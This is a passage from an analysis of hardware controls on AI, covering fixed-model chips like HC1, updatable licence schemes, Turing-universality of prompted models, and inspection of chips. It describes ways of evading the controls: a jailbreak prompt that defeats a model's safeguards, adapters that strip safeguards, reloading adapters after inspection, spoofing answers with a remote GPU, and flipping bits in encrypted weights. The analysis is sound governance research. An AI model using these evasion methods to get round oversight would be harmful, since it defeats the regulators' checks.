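The methods that are ready depend mostly on inspectors, customs officers and cloud companies, while those that would change what a chip can do still need years of work. *Memo* aimed for convincing prototypes by the end of 2025, and Petrie and colleagues mentioned a project to build demonstration units from ordinary parts for under $5,000 each. But according to Ansari, nobody had yet manufactured the flexHEG design or tested it against physical attacks. The ratings are one researcher's reading of the published work, and companies may have made more progress in private.

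None of the 20 mechanisms is a chip with a fixed program, although one such chip, HC1, already exists and the more ambitious designs do not. Ansari also finds that research has concentrated on training and produced almost nothing on how to govern inference, and a single-model chip only runs inference.

Chip space is probably not the main obstacle. The design in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* needs fewer than 40,000 transistors for each block that checks licences. Ten thousand blocks would need at most 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. Ansari suspects that each block will need more than 40,000 once engineers add defences against attackers who measure its power use or disturb its voltage, but three times as many would still be only 1.5% of the chip's transistors.

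Time is a bigger problem. According to Ansari, the CNAS researchers expected the new chips to take four more years after that to become widespread. If companies had started in April 2026, the chips would be widespread between late 2031 and 2034. The plan also depends on a few countries controlling the production of advanced chips, because only they can require every manufacturer to include the mechanism. Ansari thinks their control could fade by about 2032, or by 2036 in a more optimistic scenario.

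*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) warns that older chips would stay in use for years with few or no guarantees, although engineers might be able to add some of the missing functions to them. Petrie and Aarne's *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) includes retrofits and changes to firmware or software.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Five include limits on how fast chips can communicate, four include kill switches and three include licences that work offline. Koopmanschap and Barten expect controls to work in facilities that inspectors know about, partly because the inspectors could cut the power as a last resort. They are more worried about hidden chips. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but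 the data centres it located held only about 3 million, or 15% of the total. Epoch was looking for large sites, so a determined search would find more. Still, neither rules built into new chips nor a policy that relies on single-model chips can restrict an old GPU in an unknown building.

### Repairing a flaw after sale

Suppose a company has sold a million chips and, six months later, researchers publish a simple prompt that makes the model ignore its safeguards. If the model runs on GPUs in the company's own data centre, the company can take it offline that day and retrain it. If customers have flexHEG chips, the authorities can remove the model from the approved list. With three-month licences, every chip would apply the new list within three months or stop working.

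The maker of a single-model chip cannot repair or withdraw the model by updating chips it has already sold. It can make new chips with a corrected version, but the old ones would still work, and a customer who wanted to misuse the model would have a reason to keep one. CNAS presents forced repair as one of the main advantages of its security module, since users would have "no choice but to update" when someone discovers a flaw in the firmware or software.

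Adapter memory would allow some repairs. The maker of a chip like HC1 could send customers an adapter trained to refuse the dangerous requests. But customers would have to install it, and the same memory could hold an adapter that removes safeguards. A filter in the surrounding software, too, works only while the operator leaves it on.

The argument from repair is much weaker for chips that stay with their maker. A company that keeps single-model chips in its own data centre and sells online access can add a filter or unplug the chips if the model turns out to be flawed. Unplugging them would lose the money the company spent on them, which might make it slower to act, but no customer could keep the flawed model running.

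For chips that leave the maker's hands, withdrawing a model is more reliable than repairing it. To withdraw a model, the authorities only need to know that it is dangerous. A repair also requires finding a change that works, and a model retrained to refuse one prompt may still answer many similar ones.

Updatable designs also have parts that nobody can update. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, the key that checks licences is in mask ROM, so no software update could replace it. A thief who obtained the authority's matching secret key could issue licences for all the chips that accept it. To recover, the chips would need a spare key built in from the start. Ansari describes a similar problem with encryption methods built into circuits. If someone breaks the method, the owner has to replace the hardware.

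Intel's SGX, a protected area inside some of its processors, shows that such flaws are a realistic concern. Intel designed it to keep programs and data safe even from the computer's owner, but researchers found a series of attacks on it, including Foreshadow and Plundervolt. A government that relied on protected hardware to restrict AI should expect similar discoveries and would want as much of the system as possible to be repairable.

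### Who controls the updates

Anyone who controls the update channel can also use it to do harm. This might be the authorities themselves or someone who has stolen their keys.

Critics have raised a similar objection to location checks. The Chip Security Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, would require such checks on advanced American AI chips (Asianet Newsable, *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*). Hoefer (2025) argues in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage* that a tracking system would give attackers a new target and could reveal sensitive locations, and that owners could easily fool it by sending its signals through other computers.

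The method Ansari describes would be harder for owners to fool. A trusted server sends the chip a cryptographic challenge and times the answer. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond and the signal must go both ways, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Sending the signal through another computer adds delay, which only makes the chip seem farther away. To make it seem closer, the owner would have to extract the chip's secret key and put it in a device near the server. Hoefer's warning about a new target for attackers is more convincing, because a record of where chips are is valuable to a thief or a hostile army whether or not the measurements are accurate.

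FlexHEG avoids part of this problem because its chips can receive licences without sending anything back, but the people who sign the updates still control the chips. Petrie and colleagues hope to prevent abuse by requiring several signatures, though requiring more signatures also makes updates easier to block. If k of n parties must sign, a thief needs k keys to install malicious firmware, and any n − k + 1 parties can block an update by refusing to sign. With three signatures out of five, both numbers are three. If all five must sign, a thief needs five keys, but a single government can block an urgent repair. If chips also stop when their licences expire, that government could shut down every chip in the system by not signing new ones.

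To guard against this, Petrie and colleagues suggest letting chips always return to one permanently approved version of the firmware. This version would limit only how many chips can work together, as in the Fixed Set. The option would protect owners from a shutdown or increasingly intrusive rules, but it would also let them use a small group of chips to run a model that the authorities had just withdrawn. If the permanent version had a bug, the authorities could not withdraw it without breaking their promise to the owners.

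Dalrymple had wanted the rules to limit what future rules could do, for example by never allowing an update that makes chips report to a government. He and his co-authors now think this is probably not feasible in early versions. Engineers would first have to define "reporting to a government" exactly, then build an unchangeable bottom layer of firmware to enforce that definition. They would have to get that layer right the first time, just as the maker of a single-model chip has to get an entire language model right the first time.

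In 2025, Petrie and colleagues concluded that the best way to protect owners would probably be to use flexHEG only to prove what a chip has done, not to force updates. An owner who kept a flawed version could no longer prove compliance with the latest rules, but the chip would still work. Used this way, flexHEG loses its main advantage over a single-model chip when the owner does not care about proving anything, which is likely true of criminals and of governments preparing to break an agreement.

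Forced updates also face political resistance. Ansari considers remote disablement politically speculative, even if engineers can build it, because countries that import chips will not want a foreign government to be able to turn them off. Those countries might more readily accept a single-model chip because the seller cannot disable it remotely.

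## Does a fixed program mean fixed behaviour?

Single-model chips and updatable controls such as flexHEG both restrict which programs a chip can run. This helps with safety only if the permitted program does a limited set of things, and some programs have no such limit. An interpreter, for example, takes another program as input and carries it out. A web browser contains an interpreter for JavaScript, so it can run code from every site the user visits without any change to the browser. If a factory built an interpreter into a chip, the owner could not replace it but could still run any other program by supplying it as input.

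The main objection to using a single-model chip as a restriction is that a language model accepts instructions as input, so fixing the model may restrict the chip's owner very little.

### A fixed circuit that runs any program

Turing's universal machine has a tape divided into squares, a head that reads and writes one square at a time, and a table of rules. Under one rule, for example, a machine in state A that reads a 0 might leave it there, move right and go to state B. Other machines of this type have different tables, such as ones for adding or sorting numbers. To make the universal machine imitate one of them, someone writes that machine's rules on the tape, next to its input, and the universal machine looks up each rule and follows it. The universal table can be very short. Neary and Woods published one in 2009 with 15 states and two symbols, which makes 30 combinations, one of which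 stops the machine.

Engineers can get the same effect with a circuit that carries out only one instruction. *Bespoke Processors for Applications with Ultra-low Area and Power Constraints* (Cherupalli, Duwe and colleagues, 2017) uses an instruction called subneg, which subtracts one number in memory from another and stores the result in place of the second number. If the result is negative, the circuit jumps to an instruction the program specifies; otherwise it continues with the next one. With enough memory, a list of subneg instructions can express any program.

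A program for 3x + 2 needs three of them. Suppose the memory holds x = 5, a total of 0, a counter of −3, the constant −1 and a result of 2.

1. Subtract x from the total, and continue with step 2 in either case.
2. Subtract −1 from the counter, which adds 1 to it. If the counter is still negative, go back to step 1.
3. Subtract the total from the result.

| Pass through steps 1 and 2 | Total | Counter |
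|---|---|---|
| First | −5 | −2 |
| Second | −10 | −1 |
| Third | −15 | 0 |

After the third pass, the counter is no longer negative, so the circuit moves to step 3 and computes 2 − (−15) = 17. To compute 5x + 2 instead, the owner starts the counter at −5. When the multiplication was in the wiring, the same change required a new chip. An inspector could check every gate of a subneg circuit, confirm that it only subtracts and jumps, and still not know what its owner uses it for.

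### Running a Turing machine on a language model

In *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, Schuurmans (2023) tested whether a language model can be an interpreter in this strict sense. The test used Flan-U-PaLM 540B, a Google model, without changing any of its 540 billion weights. A short program connected the model to an external memory of named entries. In each cycle, the program took a prompt from the memory, filled in its blanks with stored values and sent it to the model. It then searched the answer for simple commands, such as storing a value, adding 1 to a number or choosing the next prompt.

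Schuurmans wrote one prompt for each of the 15 states in Neary and Woods's machine. Each began with the same worked examples and ended with the results to choose from. Suppose the machine is in state A and the head is at square 42, which holds a 0. The program puts the 0 into the prompt for state A, and the model outputs the result for a 0. The program then writes a 0 in square 42, moves the head to square 43 and loads the prompt for state B.

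Only 29 prompts can occur, because one state does the same thing for both symbols. The model answered all 29 correctly with its randomness turned off. Every step of every computation uses one of these prompts, so the system can run any program, as long as the memory never fills up and the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt.

The model was not easy to program, even for this. Schuurmans reports that some other models failed, that the prompts had to be very compact, and that the model could not reliably follow if-then-else instructions. The model also did little of the work. In each cycle, it used a single digit to choose between at most two lines of text, which a 29-entry table could have done. The surrounding program supplied the memory and kept the cycle going.

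In *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024) accepted that the external program weakened the result, and they removed most of that program. Their system keeps its memory in a string of text that the model extends. It follows the rules of a lag system, a simple kind of computer from the 1960s. Each rule applies to a particular pair of symbols at the front of the string, adds one or two symbols at the end and deletes the first. If the rules only move the first symbol to the end, 1011 becomes 0111, then 1110. The string rotates, so every symbol eventually reaches the front, where a rule can change it.

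They translated the universal machine into 2,027 such rules and put them all in a prompt for Google's gemini-1.5-pro-001. The model applied every rule correctly. Software still had to attach the prompt to each new pair of symbols and add the model's answer to the string, but it no longer had to interpret the answers.

Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026), in *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, repeated the test on an open model, Llama-4-17B-128E-Instruct. They had also used a later Gemini model, but Google had retired it, so nobody could check that result any more. An automated search found a prompt that got the Llama model to apply all 1,857 rules of a shorter list correctly.

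Lewandowski and colleagues then tried models with random weights and no training. An untrained model cannot follow a written prompt, so they trained two other networks to translate the symbols into a code for the model and back. They tested three kinds of model with 30 random starting points, and every run succeeded once the models were large enough. They conclude that training makes a model easier to program but is not what makes it universal. The translating networks had trained on all 1,857 rules, so they may have done much of the computation. But the conclusion fits the 2024 paper's proof that a simple table for predicting the next symbol from the previous three can also be universal.

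### What the proofs leave out

A universal machine can run any program if it has unlimited time and memory and makes no mistakes, but a real model has limited time and memory and does make mistakes.

A model that can read only a limited amount of text has a finite number of possible inputs, so by itself it cannot run every program. But that number is enormous, about 10¹⁸⁴⁵³ for a model with room for 4,096 tokens and a vocabulary of 32,000. A laptop also has finite memory, yet people call it a general-purpose computer.

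Speed is a much more serious limit. In the 2024 design, moving the head one square to the left takes 2n steps on a string of n symbols. Moving it one square to the right takes

n(n − 1)² + 3n

steps, because information travels easily in only one direction around the rotating string. For 100 symbols, that is 980,400 steps. Each step adds a symbol that the model writes as two tokens. At the 17,000 tokens a second that Taalas reports for HC1, a single move to the right would take almost two minutes. With 1,000 symbols, it would take about 33 hours.

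A small error rate would also ruin a long computation. All three papers test the rules one at a time and rely on the model to answer the same way each time a rule comes up. A model that made one mistake in a million steps would have only a 38% chance of moving the head one square to the right without an error on a string of 100 symbols.

For these reasons, the owner of an HC1 can't use its universality to run a different language model. The chip's own model needs about 8 billion multiplications for each token. Even if the chip could simulate one multiplication of another model that size with every token it generated, which is far more than the lag system could manage, the other model would produce one token every five and a half days.

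Very simple devices can also be universal if the software around them does enough. A controller that opens a valve unless two sensors are both on computes a function called NAND, and any digital circuit can be built from NAND gates. A program could therefore store numbers in memory, pass them through the valve controller two digits at a time and eventually compute anything. But that program would need a computer to run on, and the computer could do the calculation without the controller. Similarly, in Schuurmans's first system, running ordinary software through a language model gains nothing, and the model is useful only for things the surrounding computer cannot do.

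### Prompts as programs

Ordinary prompts are a greater problem for the restriction than simulated Turing machines. A user can switch a trained model from translating a letter to summarising a contract or writing a computer program by changing a one-sentence request. The user does not have to supply thousands of rules, because the model learned how to do these tasks in training.

Liu and colleagues also use this generality to justify hardwired chips, which the title of their paper calls "general-purpose cognitive substrates". They write that the language model is taking over from hardware and software as the part that makes a system general-purpose. Engineers used to build separate systems to translate text, judge whether a review was favourable and find the names of people and places, and now one model can do all three. Liu and colleagues give this argument as background and do not test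 it, but it is plausible. The generality that would attract customers to such a chip is also a reason for a regulator to expect less from fixing its program.

The weights still set some limits. An 8-billion-weight model on a chip will fail at many tasks that a larger model can do. Lewandowski and colleagues argue that such failures are not inherent limits on computation, since the right prompt could make the model produce any behaviour that a computer can. This is correct in theory but of little use in judging danger, because a prompt that spells out every step of a difficult task has to be written by someone who already knows the steps. If a chemist had to explain an entire synthesis to the model before the model could describe it, the model would have added almost nothing.

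Safety depends more on what someone without expertise can get from the model with reasonable effort. Testers can measure this before a company prints the chip, but their results depend on how they use the model, and a later user may have better prompts or software.

### What surrounding software adds

Schuurmans's 2023 system is a very small example of what developers now call an agent, a language model that works in a loop with other software. The software looks for commands in the model's answers and carries them out. In that system, the commands could only change entries in the memory and choose the next prompt. If a developer adds commands, called tools, to search the web, send an email or run a program, the same weights can do very different work. With a tool that runs programs, a fixed model can write a program and have a general-purpose processor run it, instead of slowly simulating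 a processor itself.

Stored notes get around the limit on how much text the model can read at once. The software can save part of an answer in a file and put it into a prompt a week later. The model's weights stay the same, but its answers now depend on what happened before.

Repeated calls let a model attempt a task that is too long for one answer. Schuurmans cites least-to-most prompting, in which the model divides a hard question into simpler ones. The software then sends these to the model in order and includes the earlier answers in each new prompt. A developer can also give one model several roles, with one prompt for writing a program and another for checking it for mistakes.

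Software that checks the answers can make a weak model much more useful. Suppose a task has 20 steps and a model gets each one right 90% of the time. It will complete the task about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). If the software can detect failures and have the model try each step up to three times, each step succeeds 99.9% of the time and the whole task succeeds 98% of the time. This assumes that the attempts fail independently, which is optimistic because a model often repeats its mistakes. The check must also be reliable. Software can run a computer program's tests, but it cannot easily check whether a business plan is sound.

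A very fast chip makes these methods more practical. At 17,000 tokens a second, HC1 could write about a thousand answers of 1,000 tokens each in a minute, if the rest of the system kept up. A safety test that gave the model one attempt at each question could therefore underestimate what the finished product can do. Anyone who controls the surrounding computer could also add tools, notes and repeated calls after the test, without changing the chip.

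### Programs with few possible outputs

Fixing a program restricts behaviour much more when the program can produce only a few outputs. A chip that sorts photographs into ten categories can only answer with one of ten labels. This is true even though nobody could test every input, since even a small colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels takes up about 150,000 bytes. If someone shows the chip a photograph of a page of instructions, it will put the page in a category and will not follow the instructions. By comparison, a language model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens has about 10¹⁸⁰² possible answers of 400 tokens.

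A controller for a relief valve has only two outputs, open and closed. Engineers can design the plant to survive both possible mistakes, opening the valve when it should stay closed and failing to open it when it should. This is a large part of why hardwired protection works in nuclear power stations.

Even a device with a small range of outputs can do harm. The signal that a camera has detected a person could open a shop door or fire a weapon. The manufacturer can fix which signal the chip gives for each picture, but whoever installs the chip decides what the signal controls. If the device has only ten possible signals, a buyer or a regulator can still find out what it controls by following ten wires, or one wire that carries ten codes. This is harder with a language model, because its output can contain a request to any software that reads it.

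### Removing the gates a program cannot use

Devices such as sensors and medical implants often contain a general-purpose processor that runs the same program for its entire life. Cherupalli and colleagues developed an automatic way to remove everything from such a processor that its program does not need, to save space and power.

The software simulates the processor gate by gate as it runs the program, with every outside input marked as unknown. Sometimes an unknown input makes no difference. For example, an AND gate with a 0 on one input outputs 0 whatever the other input is. When the program's next step depends on an unknown value, the simulation follows every possible path. The software then replaces each gate whose output never changes, for any input to the program, with a constant 0 or 1.

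Removing one gate often makes others simpler or unnecessary. For example, an XOR gate outputs 1 when its two inputs differ. If one input is always 1, the output is the opposite of the other input, so an inverter can replace the gate.

Cherupalli and colleagues applied the method to the openMSP430, a small processor, with 15 programs. On average, the tailored designs took up 62% less area, used 50% less power and ran their programs just as fast. A search program could never use the processor's multiplier, so its version had none. The researchers also proved that a tailored processor gives the same results as the original for its own program, whatever the input.

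A processor tailored to one program can often run others. To imitate small software corrections, Cherupalli and colleagues altered six of their programs, and about 70% of the altered versions ran correctly on processors tailored to the originals. They consider this an advantage, because customers can fix some bugs without replacing the chip. A designer who wants to allow any update can keep the gates needed for subneg, a single instruction from which any program can be built. This adds 8% to area and 10% to power on average. A designer can therefore remove more than half of a processor and still leave it able to run any program, though slowly.

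The method also gives no clear boundary between permitted and forbidden programs. Suppose the original program always sets the last eight digits of a number to zero before adding it to another. The software may then remove the part of the adder that handles those digits. Another program that uses the same add instruction without zeroing those digits first would get wrong answers, and the chip would give no warning. To use such a processor as a restriction, an engineer would also have to put its program in read-only memory.

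What a processor tailored to one program can do would still depend on the program. If an engineer tailored a processor to a JavaScript interpreter, the tailoring software would have to treat the script as an unknown input and keep every gate that any script might use. The finished chip would contain only what the interpreter needs, but it could run any script that fits in its memory.

### Three questions to ask about a device

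How far a fixed program limits a device depends on what inputs the device accepts, what it can store between inputs, and what its outputs can act on. A device that accepts only two sensor readings cannot receive instructions. A device without storage cannot carry out a long task unless something outside it keeps the intermediate results. If a device's outputs reach a general-purpose computer, the whole system may be able to do anything that computer can do.

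The answers should describe the complete machine, not just the chip.

| Machine | Inputs | Storage between inputs | What the outputs act on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valve controller made of fixed gates | Two sensor signals | None | One valve |
| Image classifier in a sorting machine | Any photograph | None | An arm that moves objects into ten bins |
| HC1 behind a simple chat page | Any text | The current conversation | The person reading the answer |
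| HC1 in a loop with tools and files | Any text, including web pages and emails | As much as the disk holds | Every program, account and device that the tools can reach |

The last two machines contain the same chip with the same weights. The chat page can still do harm through the model's answers, so safety testers need to examine them. For the machine with tools and files, testers also need to examine the software and its connections, which the owner can change without changing the chip.

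## Can the restriction be altered, and can it be checked?

Mask ROM protects only the weights stored in it. Every published design for running a language model on fixed hardware also relies on something the owner can rewrite, on the chip or next to it. An inspector would need to know how much these writable parts can change the model's answers, and would need a way to confirm that the ROM holds the approved weights.

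### What each design leaves writable

| Design | What someone can still write | Where it is |
|---|---|---|
| HC1 | Adapters, KV cache, the limit on text length | Memory on the chip |
| Wang and colleagues | Adapters, KV cache | Memory on the chip |
| Liu and colleagues | KV cache, embedding tables | KV cache on the chips and in memory beside them; tables in memory beside them |
| Li | Splitting text into tokens, KV cache, comparing tokens, picking the next token | The host computer |

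An adapter affects every conversation until someone replaces it. Zhang and colleagues tested models with and without adapters, so their results also show what a customer would lose if a chip did not accept adapters. Without its adapter, their model of about 7 billion weights dropped from 15.1 to 10.8 on DROP, a reading test that involves some arithmetic, and from 23.3 to 20.9 on a news summarising test. Its general ability to predict text hardly changed, so the adapter mattered most for specific tasks, which are what customers usually want adapters for.

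Limiting the size of adapters would not reliably limit their effect. One of Zhang and colleagues' adapters added 0.37% to the model's weights but raised the share of exactly right answers on the SQuAD reading test only from 3.80% to 3.87%. Another, less than half as large, corrected a different part of each layer and raised the share to 8.04%. None of these tests tried to remove a model's safeguards, which might take a smaller or a larger adapter.

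Adapters also need little memory. An adapter with 0.22% as many weights as a 7-billion-weight model, at 6 bits each, takes up about 12 of the 288 megabytes of writable memory in Wang and colleagues' design. *TOM* (2026), another design for a chip with its model in ROM, cites work on adapters whose weights have only three possible values. These would take up even less memory.

How easily a maker could leave adapters out depends on the design. Zhang and colleagues give adapters a small, separate arithmetic unit in each layer, which a maker could omit. In Wang and colleagues' design, the same units store and process both adapters and the KV cache, so a maker would have to block adapters without blocking the cache. Makers also have a commercial reason to keep adapters. Wang and colleagues use them to answer the objection that nobody can update a ROM, and *TOM* calls LoRA a "conceptually ideal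 partner" for such chips.

As a compromise, the chip could accept only signed adapters, which it would check the way the proposed off-switches check licences. Customers could still adapt the model, but someone would have to test each adapter and keep the signing key secret.

Liu and colleagues keep the embedding tables in ordinary memory, so altering them is another way to change what the model does. For each token, the system looks up a list of 2,880 numbers and passes it to the first layer. If someone swapped two lists, the model would read one word wherever the text contained the other. Someone with access to the table could also enter lists that match no real word, giving the model inputs that no typed prompt could produce. GPT-oss has a vocabulary of about 200,000 tokens, so the table holds about 580 million numbers, or 0.5% of the model. Moving it into ROM would take up chip area, but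 the customer would lose nothing because the table does not normally change after training.

The KV cache has to stay writable, though a designer can keep it on the chip, where it is harder to reach. Someone who can write to it can give the model a record of a conversation that never happened. Liu and colleagues give each of their sixteen chips a buffer of 320 megabytes and send anything that does not fit to outside memory. For every token, the model stores

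2 lists × 8 heads × 64 numbers × 36 layers = 36,864 numbers

If each number takes 16 bits and every layer keeps the whole text, the sixteen buffers can hold about 69,000 tokens. That is about 320 tokens for each of the 216 conversations the system can handle at once. Without outside memory, the owner would have to accept much shorter texts or far fewer users.

Li's chip has no writable memory, yet it gives its owner the most control because the host computer does so much of the work. In each of the 32 layers, the host compares the current token with the earlier ones and sends the result to the chip as a list of 4,096 numbers. The chip accepts any values, so the host could add a correction to them, with much the same effect as an adapter. Li's list of the tables wired into the chip also omits the output projection, which Llama-2-7B uses after each comparison. If the host handles that step,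 about 540 million weights, or 8% of the model, are in ordinary software. The host also picks each token from the model's scores, so it can skip the highest-scoring ones.

Moving this work onto the chip would remove most of that control and make the system faster. Li suggests adding 256 megabytes of memory to hold texts of 2,000 tokens, which would add 51 square millimetres and $8 to each chip and reduce the delay from 50 to 10 milliseconds. But by Li's count, each token produces 16 kilobytes of keys and values in each layer, or 512 kilobytes in all, so 256 megabytes would hold only about 500 tokens. Storing 2,000 would take four times as much memory, which would add about 205 square millimetres and $32 to each chip.

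Picking the token on the chip has a different drawback. Developers often want to control the choice, for example to make the model answer in a format that other software can read, and a fixed circuit would not let them. Liu and colleagues already include a fixed circuit for this and list a programmable version as future work.

Even a chip with none of these openings may share a machine with programmable hardware. AMD plans to use Taalas's technology alongside its Instinct GPUs, according to *AMD купила разработчика ИИ-чипов Taalas*. An inspector who approved the fixed chip would still have to check the GPUs.

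### Locking an FPGA

On an FPGA, the writable part is the bitstream. Manufacturers offer encryption and authentication to protect it. Encryption hides the design from anyone who copies the file, because only a chip with the right key can decrypt it. Authentication lets the chip detect changes. The designer uses a key to calculate a short tag from the file, and the chip refuses to load a file that does not match its tag. To use an FPGA as a restriction, a government could require fuses that make authentication permanent and disable the connections that engineers use for testing. The owner could then load only the bitstreams that the holder of the key had approved.

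Encryption alone would not stop an attacker from altering a model's weights. *Tessera* (2026) describes a system that decrypts the weights as they arrive from memory. It uses a common method that flips each data bit where the matching bit of a secret string is 1. If the data is 0101 and the secret is 0110, the encrypted version is 0011. If an attacker changes the first bit to make 1011, the chip decrypts this to 1101, which is the original data with its first bit changed. The attacker can therefore alter a chosen bit without learning the data or the secret. *Tessera* calls this a "security-critical gap", because a few changed bits can quietly make the model less accurate or cause particular mistakes. The proposed remedy is to add tags to the weights and stop the transfer when a tag does not match.

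A language model on an FPGA would need tags of this kind even if nobody could change the bitstream, because its weights are in separate memory. If the owner could rewrite that memory after the machine starts, the FPGA would have to check the weights as it read them, for every token, rather than only once at startup.

Even with both protections in place, someone could change the model on a locked FPGA by obtaining the secret key or finding a flaw in the circuit that checks bitstreams. As with the key in an off-switch, no update could repair such a flaw. Changing the weights in an HC1 would be harder, because someone would have to alter microscopic metal inside a finished chip.

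### Copying the weights

Changing the weights in a chip is a separate problem from copying them, and Li's paper is mainly about copying. It estimates that extracting a model's weights costs $2,000 when they are in software and more than $50,000 when they are in a chip's wiring.

The details in the paper do not fit these totals well. For the software copy, Li lists free tools and less than an hour of work, and a chart in the paper starts at $1,000 instead of $2,000. To copy the chip, a thief would have to remove its layers one at a time, photograph each with an electron microscope and reconstruct the circuit from the pictures. Li estimates that this would take specialists three to six months, with equipment that costs $500,000 to $2 million to buy or $5,000 to $10,000 a day to rent. At those rates, $50,000 would cover five to ten days. Renting the equipment every working day would cost between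 about $325,000 (65 days at $5,000) and $1.3 million (130 days at $10,000), plus salaries. The $50,000 estimate is therefore reasonable only if the thieves spend nearly all of their time analysing pictures they have already taken.

An attacker might be able to work out the weights more cheaply by taking many measurements of the chip's power use, which follows the same pattern whenever the chip repeats a calculation because the weights never change. Li prices the main equipment at $70,000 and accepts that this might make an attack easier to attempt. But such attacks usually recover keys of 128 to 256 bits, and Li expects that recovering billions of weights would need new techniques. Defences would add 10–20% to the chip's area and power use. All of these figures are estimates, since nobody has made the chip.

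Even an extraction cost of $1.3 million would not protect the most valuable models. A thief has to extract the weights only once and can then copy them for free. Stealing a model that cost $50 million to train would cost less than 3% of that amount. Li recommends further protection for such models.

*Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) describes building the weights into the silicon as the most radical way to protect a model, because the model cannot then be separated from the hardware. Less radical options are to encrypt the weights and decrypt them only inside a protected area of a processor, or to make them work correctly only on a chip with a certain physical fingerprint. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) instead recommends a secure weight module, a tamper-resistant device that would store the weights and do all the calculations with them. It would have no general-purpose software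 and would accept only a few kinds of request. The two approaches could be combined by putting a chip with its weights in metal inside a tamper-resistant enclosure.

In *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware*, Clifford, Saravanan and colleagues study how to stop a model from running on unauthorised machines. Their stronger method scrambles the weights with a key derived from the physical properties of the authorised hardware. The key could come from the number of clock cycles a GPU takes for certain operations, but this has fewer than 20 bits of randomness. In the best version of the method, an attacker would need about 1.3 seconds to test each key on a small image model, so trying all 2²⁰ keys would take 16 days. The ones and zeros that appear in SRAM when a chip starts up would give a key of more than 256 bits, which has too many possible values to try, but reading them requires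 firmware support that is still missing.

Their weaker method trains the model to work badly with any number format except the one that the authorised hardware uses. Someone without that hardware can imitate it in software, but doing so roughly halved a language model's speed in their tests. Neither method limits what else an authorised machine can run. An inspector could also use the SRAM fingerprint, by recording it after approving a chip and checking on the next visit that the owner had not replaced the chip.

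An open model's weights are already public, so a thief who spent months taking apart an HC1 would get only a less precise copy of a model that is free to download. A chip built for an open model can still guarantee which weights it is using, because that guarantee does not depend on keeping them secret. If the model is secret, theft would weaken the restriction, because the thieves could fine-tune their copy on GPUs to remove its safeguards.

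### Comparing answers

The easiest way to check a chip is to give the same prompts to it and to a trusted computer running the approved weights. But even an HC1 built as declared would often give different answers from the original Llama 3.1 8B, because it uses the coarsely rounded weights that Bajic describes. For a fair comparison, the inspector would need those rounded weights from Taalas and an exact description of the chip's arithmetic.

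Two digital machines with the same weights, the same arithmetic and no randomness should give identical scores for every possible next token, so comparing a machine's output with the approved model's would soon expose a substitute. If the substitute produced a different token 10% of the time, its chance of matching the approved model for 100 tokens in a row would be 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000.

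Manufacturing faults make the comparison less exact. A chip with billions of weights might have a few faulty ones. Inspectors who reject every chip with a small mismatch may reject many that nobody has tampered with, but if they allow small mismatches, someone could hide small changes among them.

Comparing answers also cannot rule out that a chip responds differently to rare prompts. It might match the approved model on every prompt except those containing one particular ten-token phrase. About 10⁴⁵ ten-token phrases are possible, so inspectors could test even a chip as fast as HC1 for years without finding that one.

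The owner can interfere with the test too. Adapters in SRAM disappear when the power goes off, so an owner could restart the machine before the inspection and load an adapter afterwards. If the inspector sends the prompts over a network, the answers might come from a GPU elsewhere running the approved model. Measuring the speed of the answers would help, because a GPU could hardly match HC1's 17,000 tokens a second for one user. But fast answers would only show that a fast chip was present during the test, and the owner could use other machines for the rest of the day.

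### Taking chips apart

Inspectors could also check the weights directly by choosing finished chips at random, removing the upper layers and comparing photographs of the wiring with the approved design. This is similar to what a thief would do to steal the weights, but easier because the inspectors already know what they should find.

Designs that keep the weights in a few metal layers, such as Liu and colleagues' and Taalas's, would make inspection easier. Inspectors could study the shared layers thoroughly once and then concentrate on the few that change with each model. They would still need to know how those layers represent a weight, but The Next Platform reports that Taalas keeps the precise workings secret. Bajic told the publication that a single transistor can store four bits and do the associated multiplication, using a trick that "we don't want to broadcast". A government would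 probably have to require Taalas to explain this before approving the chip.

A layout that is easy for inspectors to read is also easy for thieves to read. If the model is secret, any inspector who can confirm the weights could also leak them. The maker of a chip for an open model has no weights to hide and can give inspectors a full description of how the metal represents them. Taking chips apart to check them therefore suits open models best, but a restriction on the chip is also easiest to avoid for those models.

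The inspection destroys the chip, so inspectors can only take samples. If a fraction f of the chips are false and the inspectors open n of them, the chance of finding at least one false chip is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 1% of the chips are false, opening 300 gives a 95% chance of finding one, whether the maker produced a hundred thousand or a million. But if only ten chips in a million are false, the chance is about 0.3%. Sampling can show that nearly all the chips are genuine, but it is unlikely to find a few that someone altered for a particular customer. Opening 300 chips would also cost $1.5–3 million at Li's prices, even if each needed only one day with rented equipment, and a modern chip may well take longer because its wiring is so fine.

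### Supervising the factory

If inspectors supervise production, they do not have to destroy any chips. They could generate the layout from the approved weights and confirm that it matches the file the factory uses to make its photomasks. They could then watch the factory print the chips and seal the masks between runs. For Liu and colleagues' design, they would need to guard ten masks for each of the sixteen chips, plus the 60 that all the chips share.

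Chip designers already do part of this. Liu and colleagues' layout passed a standard software check that compares the layout with the intended circuit. The check can find accidental mistakes, but because it uses the designers' own tools and files, it would not expose a designer who had put something extra into both the layout file and the circuit file. It also does not show that the finished chip matches the layout.

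Liu and colleagues suggest that a factory could make wafers in advance with everything except the model's wiring, and add that later. Inspectors who arrived only for that last stage would see the weights go into the metal but not how the factory made the transistors underneath. Inspectors would also need to track the chips after they left the factory, because someone could swap them during packaging or put a second chip in the same package.

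Getting access to the factory could also be difficult. HC1 is made by TSMC, which makes chips for many companies and has to protect their designs. A government could inspect factories on its own territory, but to inspect one abroad it would need the agreement of both the manufacturer and the host country.

Nobody appears to have published a test that uses any of these methods to check a finished single-model chip against its approved weights. The methods would work best together, since sampling could reveal a change made at the factory while inspectors were absent, and comparing answers could detect a chip that someone swapped later.

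### Hidden circuits

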